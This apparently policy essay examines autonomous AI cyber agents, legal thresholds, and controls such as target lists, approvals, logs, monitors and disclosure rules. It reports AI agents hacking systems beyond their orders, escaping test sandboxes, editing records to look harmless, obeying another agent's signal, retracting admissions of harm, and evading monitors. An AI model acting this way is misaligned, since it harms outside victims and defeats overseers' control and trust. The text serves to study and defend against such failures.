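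Agents might also make operations more precise. Just Security describes small models that an intruder could install on a compromised machine to sort its files and send back only the valuable ones. An agent could also check whether a server supports a hospital before touching it, whereas NotPetya spread blindly. If agents follow their limits reliably, accidents could become rarer even as operations multiply, which would reduce erosion of the thresholds. But the same precision would make the thresholds easier to exploit, because a state could use it to keep a blackout just below the level at which its rival would respond.

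### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The evidence that autonomy helps states exploit the thresholds is currently stronger than the evidence that it erodes them. States already work below the threshold of armed attack, and agents make this easier. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts more intense competition between states but says the wish to avoid undue escalation will probably still restrain them. Whether autonomy is eroding the thresholds depends on facts that governments have not published.

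| Question | Evidence of erosion | Evidence that the thresholds are holding |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents stay within their orders? | They exceed them in real government operations about as often as in permissive tests | The rate in real operations is far lower, and falls with newer models |
| Can victims connect small operations? | Investigators increasingly fail to link incidents that later prove to have one source | Governments still identify campaigns and add up their effects |
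| Do officials keep control of responses? | Automated systems act in foreign networks before the two governments have spoken | Automated responses stay inside the defender's own network |
| Do victims still object? | Governments detect disruption but stop protesting, or begin to call it lawful | Governments protest and name the rule they consider broken |

The share of operations that cause serious disruption, together with how often victims respond more forcefully, is a more useful measure of whether states are moving closer to war than a count of incidents. Healey and Snyder say that if persistent engagement worked, the number or severity of state attacks should have fallen, and they see no such fall after eight years. But better detection also raises the number of known attacks, and a large increase in harmless spying would not show that states were closer to war.

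Researchers could test the effect of speed without access to secrets. They could run the same crisis war game with several similar groups of players. Some groups would have only human hackers, some would have agents allowed to respond automatically, and some would have no cyber operations at all. If the groups with agents escalated more often, the restraint seen in earlier war games would be a poor guide to the future. If they did not, the result would strengthen the argument that tacit limits can survive automation.

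## Constraints to build into the agent

Whether agents erode the legal thresholds depends a good deal on how their operators build them. A state is responsible for what its agents do and, on the better reading of the rules on force and sovereignty, for any harm it should have foreseen. Built-in limits make such harm less likely, and they suit both military cyber commands and security firms acting with a government's authority.

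Guidance written for human hackers is a useful starting point. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) proposes technical norms for governments, such as testing tools before use and keeping automated spread within boundaries. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits the National Cyber Force, which runs the UK's offensive cyber operations, to being accountable, precise and calibrated, and to using capabilities it can predict and control. AI agents are hard to predict, so most of the control has to come from outside the model.

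### Why the model should not judge its own limits

Tests that Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that it is unsafe to let a model decide which systems are in scope, even though that question is easier than deciding what the law allows. This counts against the simplest design, which would give the model the legal rules and let it decide what they allow.

When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of the reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. On a real operation, an agent might take hundreds of turns after reading its orders.

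The model also did not reliably use its ability to recognise real systems. Fresh copies of the model classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, but during the original run the model clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Opus 4.7 wrongly treated the real company's website as one it was allowed to access because it could reach the site and the name matched. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that it had no permission. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

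These tests measured whether agents stayed within a scope, which an operator can write down. Legality also depends on disputed thresholds, secret intelligence and effects in a country the agent cannot see. A model might write a competent legal opinion and still fail to apply it halfway through a task. Models can be useful legal advisers, but the limits on an agent should not depend on its own reasoning.

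### A list of authorised targets

A countermeasure cannot justify harming a state that has done nothing wrong, and a list of authorised targets reduces the risk of doing so. Operators can list the machines the agent is permitted to reach and have a gateway drop its traffic to any others. The gateway enforces the list even if the model reinterprets its instructions.

The list has to include the machines the agent passes through. Adams and colleagues point out that norms often cover only the final target. But Russian state hackers have launched attacks from hacked medical devices when something less dangerous would have worked.

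The main drawback is the time required. Staff have to investigate the network before the agent can enter it, and each new machine the agent finds needs a decision. This also wastes some of the agent's ability to find unexpected routes.

If the list is wrong, the gateway will enforce the mistake, much as the pilots in Belgrade followed an outdated map. Staff should confirm who owns each machine without relying on its name. Addresses also change hands, and one cloud server may hold data for many customers. The gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, which doesn't cover everything an agent does from inside a foreign machine, so operators need to check the agent's commands as well as their destinations.

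### Systems the agent must never touch

Hospitals, power grids, ambulance and fire services, and nuclear command systems should never go on the list. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure supports most of these exclusions. Another norm protects computer emergency response teams, so they should also be excluded. Nuclear command systems are excluded because targeting them could start a war by accident.

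A complete ban on agents entering critical infrastructure goes further than the norms, which do not prohibit spying on it. The stricter rule makes sense for agents, because one that enters a power company's systems to spy may cause a blackout that nobody ordered. Some governments would refuse to give up intelligence about power grids, but they could keep the ban for autonomous agents and leave such spying to human operators, who still need the usual legal approval.

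It can be hard for software to recognise a hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem that would mark protected medical systems, as Rain Liivoja explains in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). NATO's cyber defence centre tested one version in a 2025 exercise. The design lets attackers check for the emblem without revealing themselves, which makes them more likely to check.

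However, only medical units that qualify for special protection under the law of armed conflict may display the emblem, and many medical facilities do not. The agent therefore should not treat a missing emblem as permission to act. An operator would still need its own list of protected systems, which will always be incomplete.

### Limits on effects

Limiting an agent's effects helps keep an operation below the use of force, and preferring reversible effects matches one of the conditions for countermeasures. Operators can restrict the agent to commands that read data. If the operation requires disruption, they can cap its duration and require a test of the command that restores the system before anyone uses the one that disables it.

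Choosing reversible effects does not always mean achieving less. The National Cyber Force finds it often has more influence on an adversary by making systems work badly over a period than by shutting them down, partly because the adversary may quickly replace a system that stops working. But the force keeps destructive operations as an option, and an adversary that recovers from a temporary disruption can improve its defences.

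These limits can fail because operators do not fully understand the target. Adams and colleagues want governments to test their tools thoroughly on simulated networks, since a faulty tool can crash a computer or delete data. A simulation may still leave out a connection that nobody documented, such as the one between prepaid electricity meters and the billing server they depend on. The National Cyber Force acknowledges that it is easier to see whether technology has stopped working than to measure the effect on the adversary. Harm to bystanders is presumably at least as hard to measure.

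### Spreading and leftover access

An agent that copies itself without limit can harm states outside the dispute. NotPetya did, so no government could now plausibly call such harm unforeseeable.

Adams and colleagues recommend that worms have clear boundaries, a kill switch and rules for checking where they are before they act. They argue that smarter worms are nearly always safer. This is persuasive for a program like Stuxnet, which looked for a particular industrial system, but more doubtful for an AI agent, which may be biased towards interpreting its surroundings in ways that let it continue.

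Operators should fix the number of copies in advance and give each copy the same targets, limits and end date as the original. Copies should take orders only from the operator. In the Hugging Face breach, an agent that had paused treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation and resumed. Under these rules, the operation reaches fewer machines and may fail if its few copies are lost. A victim's backup system could still copy the agent somewhere its operators never intended.

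Access that an agent leaves behind can also be dangerous. Adams and colleagues compare two espionage campaigns. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion disabled almost all their back doors without using them. The hackers who exploited Microsoft Exchange in 2021, whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives, installed back doors on every vulnerable server they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords. This left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. An agent should protect any access it creates and remove it when the operation ends.

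### Human approval that rises with the threshold

Asking a person to approve every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. A more practical approach is to require more senior approval as the possible legal consequences become more serious. A government might use a scale like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Legal issue | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| View a public website | Usually none | Nobody, because standing permission is enough |
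| Enter a foreign machine and copy data | Sovereignty, under the stricter positions | An officer, for each network |
| Alter or disable a system | Sovereignty, if the effects are serious enough | A senior officer with a lawyer, for each action |
| Disrupt a public service or government function | Sovereignty, intervention and possibly force | A minister |
| Cause effects comparable to a physical attack | Use of force and possibly armed attack | The head of government, with people supervising every step |

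The National Cyber Force already has several approval stages, takes advice on domestic and international law, and needs ministers' approval for its activities. An agent's approval system should also control its tools, so that the agent cannot run a disabling command until the right person has approved it.

Approval is slow, which matters most during an attack. It can also become a formality if an officer receives fifty requests an hour and learns to trust the agent. The agent's explanation may also be misleading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. The officer should therefore see the exact command and independent information about the target, as well as the agent's summary.

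### Expiry dates and a reliable stop

Countermeasures must end when the wrongdoer complies, and a government may also want to stop an operation because of a ceasefire or a mistake. An expiry date makes stopping the default, because the agent's permissions lapse after, say, 48 hours unless an official renews them. The agent also halts if it loses contact with its operators for too long.

Regular contact can expose a secret operation, because defenders may notice the traffic. An agent that halts after losing contact may also abandon months of work because of an ordinary network fault. Stopping the agent does not undo its effects, and if it stops halfway through changing a database, it might leave the system in a worse state than if it had finished. The stop procedure should therefore include a tested way to restore the system.

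How quickly an agent is stopped also matters. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI told its staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A 30-minute wait may be reasonable in a laboratory, but it would be too long for an agent inside a power company's network. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

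### Logs that can show what happened

If state A says it ordered only a map of the network, state B has little reason to believe it without evidence, such as a reliable log. The log would contain the orders, the approvals, the model version and every command the agent sent. It should be kept on a separate system that the agent cannot alter, because one agent in the UK tests edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

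Operators can link the log's entries mathematically so that later changes are detectable. They could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the log, which would not reveal its contents. If the log were disclosed later, that body could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed it, but not whether it was complete.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing logs. The National Cyber Force does not normally acknowledge its operations, because ambiguity makes them more effective and disclosure could help adversaries improve their defences. A government with that policy would probably share its logs only in a crisis. The logs might also hurt its case, for example by showing that officers ignored a warning.

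Logs can prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Halting when in doubt

An honest mistake about the facts does not generally excuse a state, so an agent that is unsure whether a system is real or in scope should stop and ask. It should require positive evidence of permission before acting. Opus 4.7 instead treated a reachable website as a permitted target.

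An agent is more likely to halt if it has a working way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command did not work. In reruns of another incident, Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. In reruns from a later point, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

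The rule fails if the agent is never doubtful enough to trigger it. When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of real-world harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the admission and said there was no risk. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. A separate check on the target should therefore be able to halt the agent, however confident the agent is.

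Frequent halts would annoy operators, and defenders could cause them deliberately by making a military server look like a hospital's. These drawbacks are usually acceptable in the grey zone, where a failed operation tends to do less damage than an attack on the wrong system.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. An agent that only spies might not qualify as any of these, so a government could send it into foreign networks without an Article 36 review, but it would be sensible to review the agent anyway.

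An agent is harder to review than a missile because its behaviour depends on the model, the tools, the instructions and the network it enters. A review should therefore approve a specific combination of these for a particular kind of operation, and lawyers should repeat the review whenever part of that combination changes. Speakers at the conference Liivoja describes similarly favoured governing military AI throughout its life, with testing and legal review that keep up with changes.

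Even a careful review may not give a commander enough information. Participants in a workshop that the Lieber Institute described in January 2026 warned that existing tests often cannot add much certainty about whether an AI system is reliable. They also thought the results of malware that rewrites its own code may be hard to foresee. If the reviewers cannot say how the agent will behave in a hospital's network, it should be kept out of networks that might contain one.

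### What the laboratories changed

Since the incidents, the AI laboratories have tried to make their models less likely to cross boundaries. One suspected cause of models crossing them is training that rewards a model for completing a task even if it cheats.

One of Anthropic's remedies is to give the model impossible training tasks and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version of the model trained without them. It had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers releasing that version a mistake.

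In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. The finished Mythos 5, which started from the same point, scored about 4.1. This is fairly good evidence that the training helps, though the test was small and another model graded it.

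Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate effort to remove faulty training tasks. In April, before it discovered the incidents, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Some faulty tasks still got through because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

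Newer models do better on some tests. When the only way to complete a simulated task was to probe or break out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic believes removing faulty training tasks helped, but it did much of that work before it discovered the incidents, so these results do not measure the effect of the changes it made afterwards.

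OpenAI now rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. OpenAI described these changes in August but reported no measured effect. Later evidence is mixed. In the UK institute's October tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra usually wrote that the responses it received were fabricated.

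OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A military that runs the model without them would not automatically get this reduction. The new controls also add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

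Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded their use of AI monitors. When an agent tries to escape a test, one of Anthropic's new monitors blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

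Commercial monitors do not transfer easily to authorised offensive operations. Anthropic's cyber filters would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but they would also have blocked the legitimate exercises, because the instructions described hacking. A cyber command needs a monitor that can distinguish permitted hacking from unauthorised hacking. Another Anthropic monitor, which checks for dangerous actions by coding agents, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's attack resembled an ordinary exercise.

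The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. But without the reasoning, the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack, because the reasoning was where the model acknowledged the harm. Operators would do best to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that does not.

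### What would have protected the electricity company

State A ordered its agent only to map the company's network in state B, but the agent also disabled the billing servers in version 2 and cut power to homes in version 3.

| Constraint | Would it have stopped version 2? | Would it have stopped version 3? |
|---|---|---|
| List of authorised targets | Only if it left out the billing servers | Yes, if it left out the control systems |
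| Ban on touching the power sector | Yes, if it covered the whole company | Yes |
| Read-only commands | Yes, unless a supposedly harmless command crashed the servers | Yes, with the same exception |
| No uncontrolled spreading | No | No |
| Human approval for disruption | Yes, if the officer refused | Yes, if the officer refused |
| Expiry date and stop | Not the initial shutdown | Not the initial blackout |
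| Tamper-resistant logs | No | No |
| Halting when in doubt | Only if something registered the doubt | Only if something registered the doubt |

Limiting the agent to read-only commands would have been the most useful constraint here. A wanted only a map, so it did not need an agent that could disable a server or open a circuit breaker. Some old industrial equipment can still crash when it receives an ordinary network scan. Leaving the control systems off the target list would reduce that risk but make the map less complete.

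A ban covering the whole company would also have prevented version 1. Without it, A's agent still enters B's network and copies files, which the African Union considers a violation of sovereignty. Limiting the agent's effects cannot solve that problem, because the African Union objects to the entry itself.

If the logs had shown that nobody ordered or knowingly allowed the blackout, A could have used them as strong evidence against a claim of intervention, which usually requires intention. They would have helped less against a claim under the sovereignty rule, since states such as Canada also count unintended harm.

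### Rivals who ignore the limits

Governments may object that these constraints would help rivals who do not adopt them. A National Cyber Force official, writing as DW, makes a version of this argument in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues. DW proposes replacing the force's principle of precision with proportionality by the 2030s. Operators would set bounds within which autonomous tools could switch quickly from a planned target to another that came within reach. If the tools could not switch, a target could force operators to start planning again by fixing one software flaw.

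DW's concern about delay is reasonable, but the 2026 incidents are evidence against letting an agent switch targets. Opus 4.7 switched to an unplanned target when it could not find its flag, and it was wrong about having permission. An agent that switches targets would also have to judge proportionality in a network its operators had never studied. The UK could get some of the same flexibility by approving several alternative targets before an operation starts.

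Another chapter in the collection argues that Russia and China also operate under constraints, though theirs are meant to protect deniability and keep up political pressure. It also argues that restraint can be a strength for democracies if they combine it with openness. In the conclusion, Conrad Prince, a former senior British intelligence official, accepts that states with few constraints have more options, but considers responsible behaviour essential for democracies to keep public permission for such operations.

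The objection is weaker for some constraints. A target list, an expiry date and a working way to stop the agent mostly help a government control its own operation, so it has reason to adopt them whatever its rivals do. Bans on whole sectors and slow approvals involve a sacrifice, especially in wartime. Below the use-of-force threshold, however, a state can usually wait for an official's decision, and an accidental blackout could harm it more than a missed opportunity.

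Adams and colleagues think rivals might agree to some limits if each side accepted the same ones. A government is unlikely to give up a whole method of spying, but it might agree not to use careless back doors or attack machines indiscriminately. Investigators can often detect such behaviour from the traces it leaves. An agreement to have an officer approve each operation, or to make sure the agent could be reliably stopped, would be much harder to verify because investigators can't check either from a hacked server.

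## Access, testing, disclosure and authorisation

Limits built into an agent work only if its operator wants them to, but others can also restrain agents from outside. Developers decide who may use their strongest models and how to test them, regulators can require developers to report accidents, and governments can control their own operations and make promises to each other.

### Who may use a capable model

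A request for help with hacking can look the same whether it comes from a security tester or a spy. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to defenders, but a model that helps anyone with a plausible explanation will also help attackers who lie. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a false explanation to get Claude Code to help with its hacking. Monitoring accounts helps because the developer can look at weeks of activity instead of a single request. Anthropic caught the group this way, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

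Verified access relies on checking who the user is. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the company instead gave it to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. Such limited access is also a staged release, which gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have similar tools.

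The organisations that most need help may not benefit much, because a small team that learns about flaws faster than it can fix them is not much safer. Just Security points out that regional utilities, healthcare providers and volunteer programmers already struggle to keep up with good security practice. The open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of flaws after people flooded it with poor ones written by AI.

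Governments can also change who has access at short notice. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in early July 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. This in effect disabled the models for every customer. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in the UK by the end of that month, so the suspension must have either ended quickly or allowed exceptions.

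### Attack material and downloadable weights

A developer can also try to make a model worse at hacking by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% its predecessor had scored.

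The model therefore failed 19% of the test's tasks instead of 9.5%, but the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is not surprising, because much of hacking is reading unfamiliar code, noticing mistakes and trying again when something fails. A model that is good at ordinary programming can do most of that without having studied attacks.

Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. Most access controls work only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

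| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | They stop casual misuse, but a false story may get round them | Users can train the model to stop refusing |
| Account monitoring | The developer can detect a campaign and close the accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Verified access | Only organisations that pass a check get the strongest abilities | Anyone with a copy has them |
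| Staged release | The developer can pause or reverse it | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Leaving out attack material | The model is somewhat worse at hacking | It stays worse until someone trains it on the missing material |

There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can use an open-weight model to inspect its own network without sending sensitive data to another company. Anthropic's customers lost access in July because of an order from Washington, which cannot happen to a European government that depends on an open-weight model.

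Access controls are therefore mainly useful for giving defenders time to fix their systems. They can keep the strongest tools from criminals and from states with weak AI industries for a while, but they do little to restrain a state that trains its own models or runs a good enough open one.

### Testing without reaching outsiders

Developers and government institutes need to know how well a model can hack, but testing this is risky. In the 2026 accidents, OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement, Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had provided one on purpose.

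A routine check of the connection should have prevented Anthropic's accidents. OpenAI had a harder problem, because its agents could attack the software confining them. The safest arrangement is a set of machines with no route to the internet, plus copies of any websites the agent needs. AISI's October reruns, which used a simulator, came close to this.

The model may notice that the responses are fabricated. GPT-6 Astra usually recognised AISI's fabricated responses, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real network, which makes the test a less reliable measure of how dangerous the model is. A less reliable test is still better than an attack on a stranger, at least until the testers have shown that they can stop an agent before it does harm.

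Since their accidents, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their monitoring and can stop an agent sooner, and AISI is building a more secure testing environment. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian legislators that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

Outside evidence suggests that OpenAI's early changes were not enough. Hashim (2026) reports in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* that the research organisation Transluce found signs that OpenAI agents had been trying to hack websites since 6 March and were still doing so on 16 September. That was nearly two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

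Monitoring should not depend entirely on the people running the test, who want it to finish. Before the Hugging Face breach, managers at OpenAI missed the significance of what another team had seen. A separate monitoring team with its own view of the network traffic and the power to stop the test could act without waiting for a warning to pass through the company.

### Whom to tell, and how fast

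On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks that OpenAI's Hugging Face test had demonstrated. At the time, neither the Australian government nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

OpenAI found out about the breach in August but told no one in Australia until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that it then wrote to a generic inbox that staff check only once a day. Hashim adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and that another executive met senior officials on 14 September. Neither appears to have mentioned the breach. Kwon later said that Altman had not known about it when he met the deputy prime minister, although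 others in the company had.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". It disclosed several incidents that day but left out the Australian one. Services Australia had confirmed the portal's vulnerability only the day before, and publicity might have attracted other intruders. That may justify the omission, but not the failure to alert senior officials privately. Google was also slow to disclose. It discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies in May, and said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September.

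Part of the problem is that OpenAI wanted to give a full account, and this takes weeks. Reporting in stages would avoid the delay:

1. Within hours of finding good evidence of a break-in, the developer tells the affected organisation's security staff and the country's national cyber agency, by a channel that somebody watches at all times. It says which system the agent entered, how it got in, and whether it is still active.
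2. Within a few days, it shares the relevant logs and tells its home government, which may have its own duty to warn the victim.
3. It publishes an account once the victim has closed the way in.

A rule whose deadline starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the Medicare break-in, and it could reward a developer for not looking. The rule therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their agents and search past records.

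### Australia's hearing and planned law

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned both companies in Sydney. Chronicle.lu's *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Kwon as saying, "We would support a framework on mandatory disclosures." He said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard while dealing with the breach, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. David Masters, Anthropic's policy head for Australia and New Zealand, said his company was also open to such a law. Anthropic had searched its records and found no breaches of Australian government systems.

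The companies' support is useful, but they give up little by offering it. A common rule also binds their competitors, and supporting disclosure in general is easier than accepting a short deadline with a large fine. Both companies also want approval for big Australian data centres where they would be the main customers.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review and announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose large fines. Developers would have to report serious incidents quickly, manage major risks, let outside experts test their models and publish their safety plans (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

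The review is more cautious than the announcement. PM&C recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. It also suggests exploring options to encourage reports of near misses, including legal protection for developers who disclose them. Australia already has "limited use" rules that restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Such protection makes sense for an escape that a monitor stopped in time, since regulators could learn from it before anyone is hurt, but it is harder to justify for an intrusion that harmed somebody.

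The review also asks officials to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says the offence would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. This resembles the foreseeability approach to a state's responsibility for its agents and has the same advantage, since a company could not protect itself by failing to supervise its agents.

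To enforce such a law against a foreign developer, a government needs to be able to withhold something the developer wants. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to increase the government's leverage. Australia can also offer land and renewable energy for data centres. A smaller country whose portal an agent had entered might have little to bargain with, and would depend on the developer's home government. In October, the United States still had no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, though members of Congress had introduced a bill.

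### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the public generally. The state wants penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to fix the danger.

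The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main allegations about testing: that OpenAI promised the public careful controls while removing safeguards from experimental models, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret because it could include both harmless connections to outside websites and serious intrusions.

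No court has yet tested these allegations, and one point conflicts with OpenAI's own account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has said that its own monitoring raised an alert, which led its investigators to the connection.

The suit also shows how litigation and disclosure can conflict. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects a lawsuit over every incident has a reason to record and disclose less. But when disclosure is voluntary, a court may be the only body that can force a company to produce its logs. A reporting law with clear deadlines and some protection for reports of near misses would make the authorities less dependent on lawsuits.

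The case could also matter abroad. A Californian judgment could establish publicly what a careful developer should have expected, which would make it harder for any government to claim it could not have foreseen damage by a similar agent. The judgment would not make the United States legally responsible for OpenAI's agents.

### Who approves a government's operation

Reporting laws for companies do not cover a government's own agents. Domestic rules determine who may authorise an operation that uses them and who is told about it. In the United States, these rules depend on how the operation is legally classified. Covert action needs the president's written approval, while military cyber operations follow a separate set of rules.

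| Rule or proposal | Who approves | Who is told outside the executive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US covert action | The president | The intelligence committees of Congress, or at first only eight senior members in extraordinary circumstances | Normally before the operation |
| US sensitive military cyber operations | The president or officials with delegated authority | The defence committees of Congress | Within 48 hours afterwards |
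| UK National Cyber Force | Ministers | Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which can demand information | No fixed deadline, and generally not during an operation |
| Just Security's proposal for high-risk US operations | A senior executive official, using a written risk assessment | Not specified | Approval comes before the operation |
| Proposal by Malik and colleagues | No change to existing approvers | A legislative committee with access to secrets | Within 72 hours of authorisation |

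Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in the United States, the UK, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one of the six could lawfully receive the notice they propose. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular operations still under way. India's defence committee has no legal right to classified operational briefings at all.

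Under Malik and colleagues' proposal, the notice would confirm that somebody had assessed proportionality, and would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects. To discourage empty paperwork, the committee could hold a closed session to question the technical staff who reviewed the operation. Malik and colleagues reason that a false summary is easy to write, while several people would find it hard to keep up a false story under questioning. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea.

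The proposal covers only offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, so it would miss some of the operations that matter most here. If state A classified its agent's mission in state B as mapping a network, A's legislature might not hear of it until after the agent had caused a blackout. The proposal also excludes purely defensive tools, although a defensive agent could mistakenly disable a hospital's server in another country. It would be better to require notification whenever an agent is permitted to act in foreign networks without approval of each step, whatever the operation's stated purpose.

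An agent can also do a lot in seventy-two hours. Deeks (2020) anticipated this problem in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* Legislatures already struggle to oversee small, secret operations, and an autonomous system might bring a country close to war before its legislature knows anything has happened. Deeks also expected influence within governments to move from foreign and justice ministries to defence ministries. One example is a system that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed, or tried to develop, to detect attacks and launch counterattacks by itself, with no chance for diplomats to comment on each one.

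The important decision then comes earlier, when officials write the rules for what the agent may do. Deeks wants legislatures to build technical expertise and consider laws limiting autonomous tools, and wants civilian officials and lawyers from several agencies to help write the rules. Writing the rules in advance is the most practical approach for fast defensive systems. A slow spying operation usually leaves time for a minister to approve the mission as well.

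Governments should show a legislative committee the standing rules before any agent operates under them, and notify it within a fixed time if an agent breaks them. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks, which keeping the committee small can reduce. Reports of violations would also show legislators how often agents break the rules, which they cannot learn from the original authorisation.

### Promises between states

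Just Security considers a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents unlikely, because states have so much to gain from them and earlier attempts at cyber arms control achieved little. It recommends that states instead promise not to use these agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, and affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to agents.

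States could easily affirm that existing norms apply to autonomous agents, since few governments would claim that a norm stops applying when software chooses the steps. But the UN norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, so extending it to agents would leave out accidents. A more useful statement would commit each state to supervise its agents and accept responsibility for any foreseeable damage they cause.

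The nuclear pledge has some precedent between the United States and China. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise about cyber agents would protect the warning and communication systems that decision depends on. The two governments could add a contact line for accidents, so that either could quickly tell the other that an agent had gone out of scope and how to shut it down.

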